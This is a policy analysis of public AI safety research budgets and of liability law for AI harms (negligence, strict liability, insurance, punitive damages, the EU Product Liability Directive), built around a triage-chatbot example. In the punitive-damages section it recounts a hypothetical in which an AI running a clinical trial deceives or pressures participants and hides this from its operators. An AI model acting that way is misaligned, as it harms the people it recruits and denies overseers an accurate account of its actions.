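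The other four governments publish figures for AI but no comparable total for safety research. The European Commission puts its AI funding at about €1 billion ($1.2 billion) a year. Japan's industry ministry set aside roughly $2.5 billion for AI in fiscal 2026, mostly to develop domestic models and AI for robots. China set up an AI investment fund worth about $8 billion in 2025, though that isn't a yearly budget. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, plans to spend 13 billion dirhams between 2025 and 2027 on making its administration run on AI. That is about $1.2 billion a year, twice what Britain's AI programme spends on everything except safety.

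### Whether the two budgets compete

If deployment displaces safety research, safety budgets are likely to shrink as AI budgets grow. Britain's plans showed some sign of this in 2025, when the government cut the institute's yearly budget while promising £2 billion for AI, but the October 2026 package suggests the opposite.

The American evidence is also mixed. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise the testing centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The administration also asked for a 28 percent cut to NIST, which houses the centre, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. The stated reasons for the centre's increase include "global adoption of American AI" as well as testing, so some of the new money may support deployment.

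Grants to universities look more vulnerable. In July 2026, the White House's senior science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, even as the government pledged $5 billion for using AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Depending on how agencies divide the cuts, a university group that studies how AI models fail might lose its grant while a chemistry department gets money to use them.

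### Safety research inside companies

The government of a country with frontier developers gets some safety research without paying for it. The companies need models that customers will trust, so they employ people to look for dangerous behaviour and fix it. These researchers can study models before release, and no university could afford to train such models.

Nobody outside AI companies knows how much they spend on safety research, but it could easily exceed public spending. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. If companies spent the equivalent of 0.1 percent of that on safety research, the total would be $286 million, about five times the $55 million for NIST.

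CSIS argues that public and private AI research complement each other, because governments tend to fund early ideas while companies turn them into products. This is probably true of safety research too. A company has good reason to stop its chatbot from giving instructions for a weapon, but less reason to compare its product with a rival's or to pay for a theory that might be useful in ten years. A government can't order the company to study how a triage chatbot handles diabetic patients, and may never learn about results the company prefers to keep private. The company can also close its safety team at any time.

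A country still benefits from hosting AI developers. Their researchers can move to local universities and government bodies, and the government can tax the companies and pass laws that bind them at home. A country that only imports models gets whatever protections the developer has built in, but little of the knowledge behind them. A foreign developer may also give less attention to that country's language and hospitals.

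Britain is somewhere in between, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Britain has also persuaded foreign developers to contribute. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the £165 million of public money in the biosecurity programme, though credits cost a company less than their list price. A drawback is that the government now relies on gifts from companies whose models it tests.

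### Free-riding and specialising

Safety research is close to what economists call a public good. Once someone publishes a way to detect deception in a model, every country can use it without leaving less for the others. Each government is therefore tempted to let others pay for the research.

Suppose a $10 million project would prevent $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over the world's population. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and would avoid $41 million of harm, so it should pay for the project even if nobody else helps. Singapore has less than 0.1 percent and would avoid about $0.7 million. Its people are richer and use AI more than most, so its real share might be several times larger, but probably still less than the cost. The world would gain a hundred times what it spent. Each country gets only part of that benefit, which is one reason budgets are far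 below the several percent of GDP that was optimal in Jones's model. Britain's £60 million a year is about 0.002 percent of its GDP.

Singapore's ratio is higher than Canada's or South Korea's, and Britain spends more public money on safety than the United States even though much of the benefit goes abroad, so small countries are not simply free-riding on large ones. The Alignment Project accepts applicants from any country, and LawZero, Yale and MIT are all in North America. The UK government justifies the project partly by arguing that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive. The government may also gain influence over which problems researchers study. The Canadian and Australian institutes have joined as funders, which lets them take part in a larger programme than either could easily run alone.

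A government that relies on other countries' safety research still needs people who can read it, judge whether it applies to local systems and repeat the tests. Without them, it can make little use of the research. Researchers abroad will also miss faults that matter mainly outside their own countries.

The best argument for small countries to specialise is that safety research can be worth funding for its domestic benefits alone. Suppose Singapore spent $1 million testing how triage chatbots handle symptoms described in Malay, and this prevented $5 million of harm in its own clinics. The project would pay for itself even if no other country used the results. Arabic would be an obvious choice for the United Arab Emirates, which could share the work with its neighbours. Small countries could also specialise in testing methods, because a small team can write a good test without training a model,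 and bigger countries may then adopt it. The World Internet Conference wants more countries to have access to evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies, which would make this easier.

Specialising can't replace research on the models themselves. If every small country studied only its own language, a few large governments and the developers would be left to find out whether models deceive their operators. A joint fund could reduce this problem if each country paid in proportion to its GDP or its number of AI users. The Alignment Project is a small step towards such a fund, but its members choose how much to give, and a government that gives nothing can still read all the published results.

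## How liability changes the care companies take

Governments pay for little safety research, but they can make companies spend more on safety by holding them liable for the harm they cause. In theory, a company that has to pay for every injury will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This works less well if the company can't afford the damages or if injured people rarely win their cases, and both could happen with AI. Evidence from other industries suggests that moderate liability encourages research, while very heavy liability can drive suppliers out of a market.

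### The cheapest level of care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard theory. A company chooses how much to spend on precautions, x. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident causes harm worth h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, a company pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so the level of care that minimizes the company's total cost is also best for society.

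Suppose the maker of the triage chatbot is about to sell it to a national chain of clinics. A serious fault would cause $100 million of harm to patients, and the firm can choose between three levels of testing.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Moderate | $0.5 million | 2% | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
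| Extensive | $2.0 million | 1% | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |

Moderate testing is best. Extensive testing would halve the remaining risk, but it would cost another $1.5 million and prevent only $1 million of expected harm. But if courts award patients much less than they lose, even a firm that always pays damages may test too little.

### How negligence differs from strict liability

If a court applying negligence requires moderate testing, a firm that does it spends $0.5 million and owes nothing, while a firm that does no testing can expect to pay $3 million in damages. The firm therefore chooses moderate testing under either rule. Shavell concludes that both rules lead to the right level of care if courts make no mistakes.

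Courts need to know more to apply negligence than strict liability. Besides establishing what harm the chatbot caused, they have to work out how much testing was worthwhile and how much the firm did. This is hard in AI cases because testing methods change quickly, and a case may reach trial years after the firm made its decisions. Courts also can't see some precautions, such as how carefully engineers read error reports. A firm has little reason to pay for such precautions under negligence, but under strict liability they save it money whenever they prevent an accident.

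The choice of liability rule may also affect safety research. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence pushes developers to adopt only safety practices that are already well established. Under strict liability, a developer that finds a better method pays less in damages, so it has a reason to look for one. This argument is strong when applied to frontier models, because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe. It matters less for the triage chatbot, since the firm could already test it on known emergencies.

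The rules also affect how much of a risky product companies sell, as *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed. Under negligence, a firm that has done the required testing owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when deciding how many clinics to supply. Suppose a sale to another similar chain of clinics would be worth $1 million. Under negligence, the firm makes the sale because it pays only $0.5 million for testing, but the full cost to society is $2.5 million, so society loses $1.5 million. Under strict liability, the firm would turn the sale down because it would have to pay the full cost.

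A government that wants AI to spread quickly has a reason to prefer a negligence rule. Firms deploy more AI under that rule, while patients bear the losses from accidents that happen even when firms are careful.

Widespread use of AI could make courts less likely to apply strict liability to it. According to Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell considers the second condition a mistake. If courts applied it to AI, injured people could find it harder to get compensation as AI became more common. Under the theory, wider use strengthens the case for strict liability, because overuse does more damage when a product's total expected harm is large.

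Strict liability may also make potential victims less careful, because they know they will be fully compensated. Courts therefore often reduce or refuse compensation to victims who were careless. Such carelessness is probably a minor problem where injuries are serious, since few people would risk a serious injury for compensation.

A more important objection is that strict liability could slow useful innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. But a developer rarely collects all the benefits of its work, because customers gain more than they pay and rivals copy its ideas. If it pays for all the harm and earns only part of the benefit, it may abandon some projects that would benefit society. Weil proposes subsidising those projects directly while still charging developers for harm. But so far, much of the public money for AI goes to computing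 and general adoption rather than to products with especially large public benefits.

### When the company can't pay or the patient can't win

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a company with $30,000 that will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most it can lose. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay all the damages it owes.

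Suppose the chatbot firm could pay at most $40 million after an accident. Under strict liability, its own expected costs are now:

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected payment to patients | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Moderate | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Extensive | $2.0 million | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |

The firm does no testing, even though moderate testing is still best for society. Moderate testing lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so on average it saves the firm 1 percent of the most it could pay. That covers the $0.5 million cost of testing only if the firm could pay at least $50 million.

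A rich firm would make the same choice if victims had only a 40 percent chance of winning in court. It would pay $100 million in 40 percent of cases, or $40 million per accident on average, so every number in the table would stay the same. Rules on evidence can therefore change how much testing a firm does, as well as who gets compensation.

A negligence rule works better in this example. An untested chatbot would still cost the firm $1.2 million in expected damages, but moderate testing costs $0.5 million and removes the liability. The firm would test as long as it could pay at least about $17 million in damages. Shavell shows that this advantage holds generally, because proper care removes all liability under negligence but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability.

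The advantage disappears if both problems occur together. If the firm can pay at most $40 million and victims win 40 percent of the time, doing no testing costs it 3% × 40% × $40 million, or $0.48 million. That is slightly less than the cost of moderate testing, so the firm does no testing under either rule. Victims may well win less often under negligence because they have to prove that the firm was careless.

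Small software firms may be unable to pay for even moderate harm. Frontier developers have far more money, but they could also cause far more damage. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company could pay that sum, so inability to pay should affect its decisions mainly when the potential harm is much larger.

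Contracts can limit what a developer pays even when it has the money. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers use similar terms. If the chatbot firm paid OpenAI $200,000 that year, it could recover no more than that, even if a fault in the model cost it $40 million. Several developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims, but not for bodily injury. The patient never agreed to these terms, so they wouldn't normally stop him from suing the developer directly. But they make the developer less likely to pay if he sues only the chatbot firm or the clinic.

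### Requiring insurance or capital

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it. If Shavell's owner with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Under strict liability, moderate testing and full insurance would cost the chatbot firm $2.5 million, while doing neither would have an expected cost of $1.2 million.

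A government can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. If the insurer can check how much testing the firm has done, it will charge about $3 million for an untested chatbot, $2 million after moderate testing and $1 million after extensive testing. Adding the cost of testing gives the totals in the first table, so the firm chooses moderate testing. The firm also pays for the remaining risk in advance, which discourages sales that do more harm than good.

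If the insurer can't check how much each firm tests, it has to charge them all the same price, and testing no longer saves a firm any money. Compulsory insurance can then lead firms to take less care. An uninsured firm that could pay $60 million would choose moderate testing, because its total cost would be $1.7 million instead of $1.8 million. Once it had full cover at a fixed price, it would stop testing. Patients would then be more likely to be harmed, although those who were harmed would be more certain of compensation.

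Another remedy is to let a company sell a risky product only if it has enough money to pay for accidents. A minimum of just over $50 million would make the chatbot firm choose moderate testing under strict liability. But it would also exclude a start-up with $10 million that could easily afford the $2.5 million its product costs society on average. Shavell (2005) recognises this drawback in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. In AI, such a rule would favour the largest companies, which already have fewer competitors.

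Courts could also make a richer party share the liability, if that party can influence how careful the firm is. For the chatbot, this might be the developer of the underlying model. Direct regulation works even on a company with no money, but the regulator has to know which tests to require. A firm that meets the requirements also has no reason to consider the remaining harm when deciding how much to sell. Shavell's 1986 paper suggests combining several remedies, since each is imperfect.

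### What insurers cover

Compulsory insurance would make AI companies more careful only if insurers could tell careful companies from careless ones. At present they often can't, and some are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage altogether.

Older business insurance policies may cover losses from AI because nobody thought to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, now offers three optional exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026).

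| Part of the policy | What the exclusion removes |
|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| General liability, personal and advertising injury only | Personal and advertising injury, which can include defamation |
| Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

An exclusion for bodily injury could leave the chatbot firm without cover for the diabetic patient's claim. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some other kinds of policy, such as cover for company directors and for professional mistakes. It applies to claims involving any "actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could lose its cover because the other side's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

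It is too early to know how widely insurers will use these exclusions. More than 60 American insurers have filed them with state regulators, but filing only gives an insurer the option. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. About 40 percent of the AI exclusions filed in the first months of 2026 were for policies that pay once a claim exceeds a company's ordinary cover, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by Big “I”, an association of insurance agents. These policies matter most for very large harms.

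Regulators rarely reject these requests. CSIS cites a report that regulators approved more than 80 percent of them. The Big "I" article puts approvals at just over 41 percent and rejections below 1 percent, which suggests that most of the other requests were still pending.

Some insurers do sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million, which is half the harm in the chatbot example. AIUC requires certification against its own safety standard, with outside tests every three months. Munich Re pays out when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. These insurers measure something about the product, so their cover could encourage care. But AXA XL's AI cover is only for companies that build or deploy their own models, which leaves out businesses that use a service such as ChatGPT.

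Insurers have good reasons to be cautious about generative AI. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed it against nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. According to CSIS, it failed three because the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too hard to estimate, and customers know much more about their AI systems than insurers do. Estimating the average loss may be less of a problem than CSIS suggests. Its examples range from C$812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, but these are very different kinds of claim, and an insurer could price them separately.

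The largest possible loss is a harder problem. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having an accident at the same time. If thousands of clinics use chatbots built on one model, a fault in that model could lead to claims from all of them at once. Insurers also have little past data for estimating how often this might happen. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in a loss such as a cyberattack.

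The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as happened with cyber insurance. They may well be right about the supply of insurance, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to check their customers' security. If AI insurance develops similarly, it could compensate more victims without making companies more careful.

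CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations that would check AI systems on behalf of insurers and others. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS paper, so the paper's endorsement deserves some caution. Still, Shavell's theory independently supports some kind of checking, because compulsory insurance at a fixed price can reduce the care companies take.

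CSIS also expects exclusions to slow deployment, since many businesses avoid activities they can't insure. This is plausible but still mostly a prediction, because the standard exclusions have only been available since January 2026. China's government is trying to use insurance to speed up deployment. In March 2026 it issued guidelines to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies, supported by a national system of risk reserves. Chinese companies may deploy more AI as a result, but they will have a reason to be more careful only if insurers charge careless companies more.

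### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

No insurance policy or company could pay for the worst AI catastrophes, and the courts might not survive them. Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation and are normally used to punish especially bad behaviour.

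In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its operators. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to compensation.

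According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. The $2 billion award would achieve this only if a risky system were certain to have a smaller accident that led to a successful lawsuit. If the chance of that were one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion to give the same incentive. Many companies couldn't pay that much, which would again weaken the incentive.

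American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. In this example, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

Courts would also need to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Weil points out that regulators have to make similar judgements, usually before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can learn from the accident. But a regulator can require a test without deciding whether the risk is 0.2 or 0.02 percent, whereas a jury using Weil's method would award $2 billion at the higher figure and $200 million at the lower.

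Developers might respond to liability by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and proposes giving most weight to accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That makes sense in principle, but researchers would need to know which small failures share a cause with large ones.

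Weil also supports compulsory insurance, with the amount of cover required increasing with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't buy enough cover, or persuade investors to provide the money instead, couldn't deploy the model. Specialist cover is now limited to $50 million and OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to $300 million, so meeting a requirement of several billion dollars would depend mostly on how much investors were willing to set aside. The requirement could delay deployment considerably, which Weil would accept if neither insurers nor investors were willing to bear the risk.

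### Liability and innovation in other industries

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared liability costs with research spending and new products among American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised firms' research spending relative to their size by 15 percent. A firm that would otherwise spend 2 percent of its sales on research would spend 2.3 percent. Low and moderate liability costs increased innovation, while very high costs reduced it.

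This fits the theory, since research can make products safer and so reduce future damages. But firms with risky products may do more research for other reasons, and the figures don't separate safety research from the rest. The study also can't show where AI companies are on the curve, because nobody knows how much they will pay in damages.

Changes in state law give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, for example by capping damages for pain and suffering. They compared medical device patents before and after these changes with patents in other states. The caps reduced patenting by about 14 percent. The effect was strongest in fields where patients sue most often, though the caps did not seem to affect the most valuable patents.

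The caps protected doctors rather than device makers, so the likely explanation is that doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits were less interested in buying devices that prevent injuries. Something similar could happen with AI. If clinics have to pay for bad triage advice, they will want better-tested chatbots, and software firms will have a reason to develop them. A law that protects clinics to encourage deployment could weaken that demand. However, patents are only a rough measure of safety, and software firms can improve a product without patenting anything.

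Galasso and Luo's later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), shows that liability can also discourage innovation. Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company, failed in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. DuPont won nearly all the cases but had to pay for its defence, and large suppliers became unwilling to sell materials for permanent implants. Implant patents then fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits.

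The chatbot firm resembles Vitek, and the developer of its model resembles DuPont. The firm may have little money, which gives patients a reason to sue the developer. Making the developer share the liability would help patients get compensation, but it could also lead the developer to ban medical uses, since triage may bring in only a tiny part of its revenue. Unlike DuPont, which had little control over how Vitek designed its implants, an AI developer can often improve its model's medical answers. OpenAI also has its own health product, which suggests that the company wants this market. Developers are probably more likely to withdraw from small markets where damages could be large.

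Contraceptives are another case where liability may have discouraged useful products. In an overview, Viscusi cites a 1990 report in which the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the United States had fallen ten years behind Europe in developing new contraceptives, partly because of liability costs. This is weaker evidence than the implant study, because American and European markets differ in many other ways.

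The evidence on AI companies from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about lawsuits and demand for insurance. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, including China and the United States. More than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. This suggests that businesses take the possible losses seriously, but it doesn't show that they or their suppliers test AI more carefully as a result.

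A pilot scheme in Connecticut may provide better evidence. From July 2027, the state can license up to five private organisations to check AI systems, and companies that pass can cite the result in their defence if someone sues them. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the scheme. Participation is voluntary, so the evaluators will need to know how careful the companies were before they joined.

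### Limits on liability for nuclear power and vaccines

Governments have sometimes limited liability to encourage companies to deploy a technology. In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't fully cover American nuclear power stations, and companies were unwilling to build them without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. Today each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and all reactor operators share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide what to do. The act now runs until 2065.

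A legal cap on liability has the same effect on incentives as being unable to pay. An operator has no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap, just as the chatbot firm ignored everything above $40 million. The United States relied on strict regulation of reactors to make up for this. Weil argues that this approach can't work for frontier AI because nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, as regulators do with reactors. He also blames strict regulation for almost stopping the growth of nuclear power, so the cap may have helped the industry start without securing long-term deployment.

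CSIS is more favourable to a version for AI, proposed by AIUC, researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and others. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry fund would cover the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses above that. Companies would still have a lot of their own money at stake, and if one developer's accident cost the others money, they would have a reason to press each other to be careful. However, developers in a race might not want rivals to inspect their work.

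CSIS acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear power has limits. A nuclear accident in the United States would start at one of roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, but a fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. Congress would need to define in advance which losses count as coming from the same AI failure, or lawyers could argue about it for years.

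Congress limited vaccine makers' liability after lawsuits threatened the supply of vaccines. By the mid-1980s, two of the three American companies that made the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had left the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its yearly sales. In 1986, Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. In return, the law restricted lawsuits against the manufacturers, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that it bars claims over a vaccine's design.

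The tax that finances the vaccine injury compensation fund does not rise when a company's vaccine causes more injuries, so the fund gives manufacturers little extra reason to be careful. Regulators have to provide that incentive by reviewing vaccines before they go on sale. Most countries do not require similar approval for general-purpose AI models, though a medical regulator might require it for a triage chatbot.

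Vaccination also protects other people from infection, which helps to justify limiting manufacturers' liability. Manufacturers earn nothing from this wider protection, so full liability could leave a country with too few vaccines. AI that finds security holes in widely used software might qualify for limited liability on similar grounds. The case is weaker for a triage chatbot, because most of its benefits go to the clinic that pays for it and the clinic's patients. Limiting liability without a compensation fund or approval before sale would make the chatbot cheaper to deploy, but the diabetic patient would be more likely to bear his own losses.

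## How an injured person proves a claim and who must pay under EU law

A company has little to fear from liability if the people it harms can't win in court. A claimant normally has to show that they suffered damage, that the product was defective or the defendant was careless, and that this caused the damage. They must then overcome any defences and find someone who can pay. AI makes most of these steps harder. Even developers often can't explain why their model gave a particular answer, the same question can produce different answers, the maker may change the system after selling it, and several companies may have helped to build it.

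Partly for these reasons, the EU replaced its 1985 law with the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. The directive keeps strict liability for defective products and makes clear that software is a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. AI developers therefore count as manufacturers. Under the old law, it was disputed whether software was a product, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The new rules should help many people whom AI physically injures, but do very little for someone who loses money or a job opportunity.

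The directive applies to products that enter the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. Suppose that in early 2027 a German software firm starts selling the triage chatbot, which uses a model rented from an American developer, and that the diabetic patient goes to a German clinic.

### Damage

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It removes the €500 deduction that the old law applied to property claims. Only individuals can claim, so the clinic can't use the directive to recover its own losses.

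The patient's stay in intensive care clearly qualifies. He can claim the medical costs he paid himself and his lost wages, because these follow from a physical injury. Whether he also gets money for pain and suffering depends on national law. If the chatbot had frightened him with a false alarm, he would have a claim only if the distress amounted to a recognised medical condition.

### Defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike in a negligence claim, the patient doesn't have to show what the firm did wrong.

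Even the easier test is difficult to apply when the chatbot's answers vary. If it recognises ketoacidosis 95 times out of 100, the patient may have received one of the five bad answers, and entering his symptoms again will probably produce a good one. The directive sets no acceptable error rate. The firm could argue that nurses also miss emergencies, while the patient could reply that people expect a triage product to recognise a well-known one. The firm would probably lose this argument if its product missed half of all emergencies, but a court would find it much harder to judge a product that missed one in a thousand.

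Several rules favour the patient. A warning such as "this is not medical advice" can't make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Once a court has found one item defective, it can treat others from the same production series as defective without examining each one. This could matter a lot for software, since thousands of clinics may run identical copies until the next update.

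The firm's best legal argument may be that the chatbot only supplied information, which the directive does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product for printing a health tip that wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument seems weak for a chatbot sold for triage, because producing advice is what that software does, whereas the newspaper was a physical object that happened to carry the tip. It is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot that someone happens to ask about their health.

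### Getting the evidence

The patient has to prove the defect, but the firm holds the test results, error reports and records of what the chatbot said. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court must order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. The firm may also have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document.

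If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It does the same in two other situations:

- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes lacking a way to record its operation where the law requires one.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

The obvious-malfunction rule will rarely help with a chatbot, because wrong advice can read as smoothly as right advice. The safety rule is more likely to help, but a claimant can't rely on the AI Act's high-risk duties until they apply. Medical device law fills some of this gap for a triage product.

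The firm also has to disclose only evidence that it has. If it kept no record of the conversation and no law required one, it doesn't lose the case for failing to produce one. Companies might respond by keeping fewer records. The clinic may have its own copy, but if the patient isn't suing the clinic, whether he can get it depends on national law.

### Causation

Even if the chatbot was defective, the patient must show that the defect caused his injury. He was already dangerously ill and might have needed intensive care anyway. Suppose 30 out of 100 such patients need it if they go straight to hospital, and 90 out of 100 need it if they go home first. Then the delay caused 60 of those 90 stays, or two-thirds, but no test can show whether his was one of them.

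In many European courts, a two-thirds chance isn't enough. The directive offers two ways around this:

1. If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link. Delayed treatment is the typical result of underrating an emergency, so this route fits the patient well.
2. If the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both, he needs to show only that what he can't prove is likely. The court then presumes it.

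According to the directive's preamble, machine learning is an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or how its features make causation hard to establish. The directive sets no percentage for "likely", but two-thirds should be enough on any ordinary reading.

The patient still has to offer some evidence, and the firm can contest every presumption, for instance with hospital records showing that the damage occurred before he reached the clinic. The directive therefore does not fully reverse the burden of proof, but the law firm Covington (2025) expects it to lead to more claims.

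### Defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the product was probably safe when it went on sale. That defence would strongly favour software companies, which often change their products after sale, so the directive rules it out if the defect came from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The chatbot firm therefore can't escape liability by showing that last month's update caused the defect, though it could defend itself if a clinic had refused to install a repair.

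The most disputed defence, called the development risk defence, is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a firm can't plead its own ignorance. This defence would be very hard to use for the triage chatbot, because a published test found that ChatGPT Health underrated the seriousness of ketoacidosis.

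A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs could be technically discoverable, even if no company would normally pay for enough runs to find it. The directive doesn't mention cost, so under a strict reading the defence would be of little use to AI companies. They might do better to argue that testers couldn't have thought of the unusual situation that triggered the fault.

The patient's own fault can reduce his compensation, for example if he deliberately hid his diabetes. Someone else's mistake cannot reduce it, so the firm still owes the full amount if the receptionist mistyped a symptom and the chatbot was also defective.

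### Who pays, and until when

The directive puts manufacturers first and makes other businesses liable mainly where the manufacturer is abroad or can't be found.

| Possible defendant | When it is liable | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a company that puts its own brand on the product | Whenever the product is defective | The German software firm |
| Manufacturer of a component | If the component was defective and made the whole product defective | Probably the American developer of the model |
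| Importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | Any company that plays this role for the American developer |
| Fulfilment company, which stores and ships goods | If there is no importer or representative in the EU | Unlikely for software |
| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | If it can't name a liable company or its own supplier within a month | A reseller |

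Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market also counts as its manufacturer.

The clinic doesn't appear in the table because it only used the chatbot. It would be a manufacturer if it had put its own name on the chatbot or built it for its own use. Because it did neither, the patient would have to sue the clinic under German malpractice law and show fault.

The American developer can argue that its model was fine for general use and that the software firm's design caused the defect. If that argument fails, both companies are jointly liable, and the patient can collect the whole sum from either. Neither a contract nor national law can limit what he receives. If every liable company is bankrupt, a government may pay him from a compensation scheme, but it doesn't have to set one up.

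The patient has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and a company he could hold liable. He must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Ordinary updates don't restart the ten years. If the chatbot went on sale in March 2027 and a small update in 2036 introduced the fault, someone injured in January 2037 would have only two months to sue.

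A substantial modification restarts the time limit for claims. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it increases or alters the danger and the manufacturer did not foresee the change in its first risk assessment. Replacing the chatbot's underlying model might qualify. But a firm that had planned for such replacements from the start could argue that it doesn't, and courts will have to decide how much planning is enough.

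### Which countries have adopted the directive

An EU directive takes effect through national laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that many countries were behind in passing theirs in late summer 2026, less than four months before the 9 December deadline.

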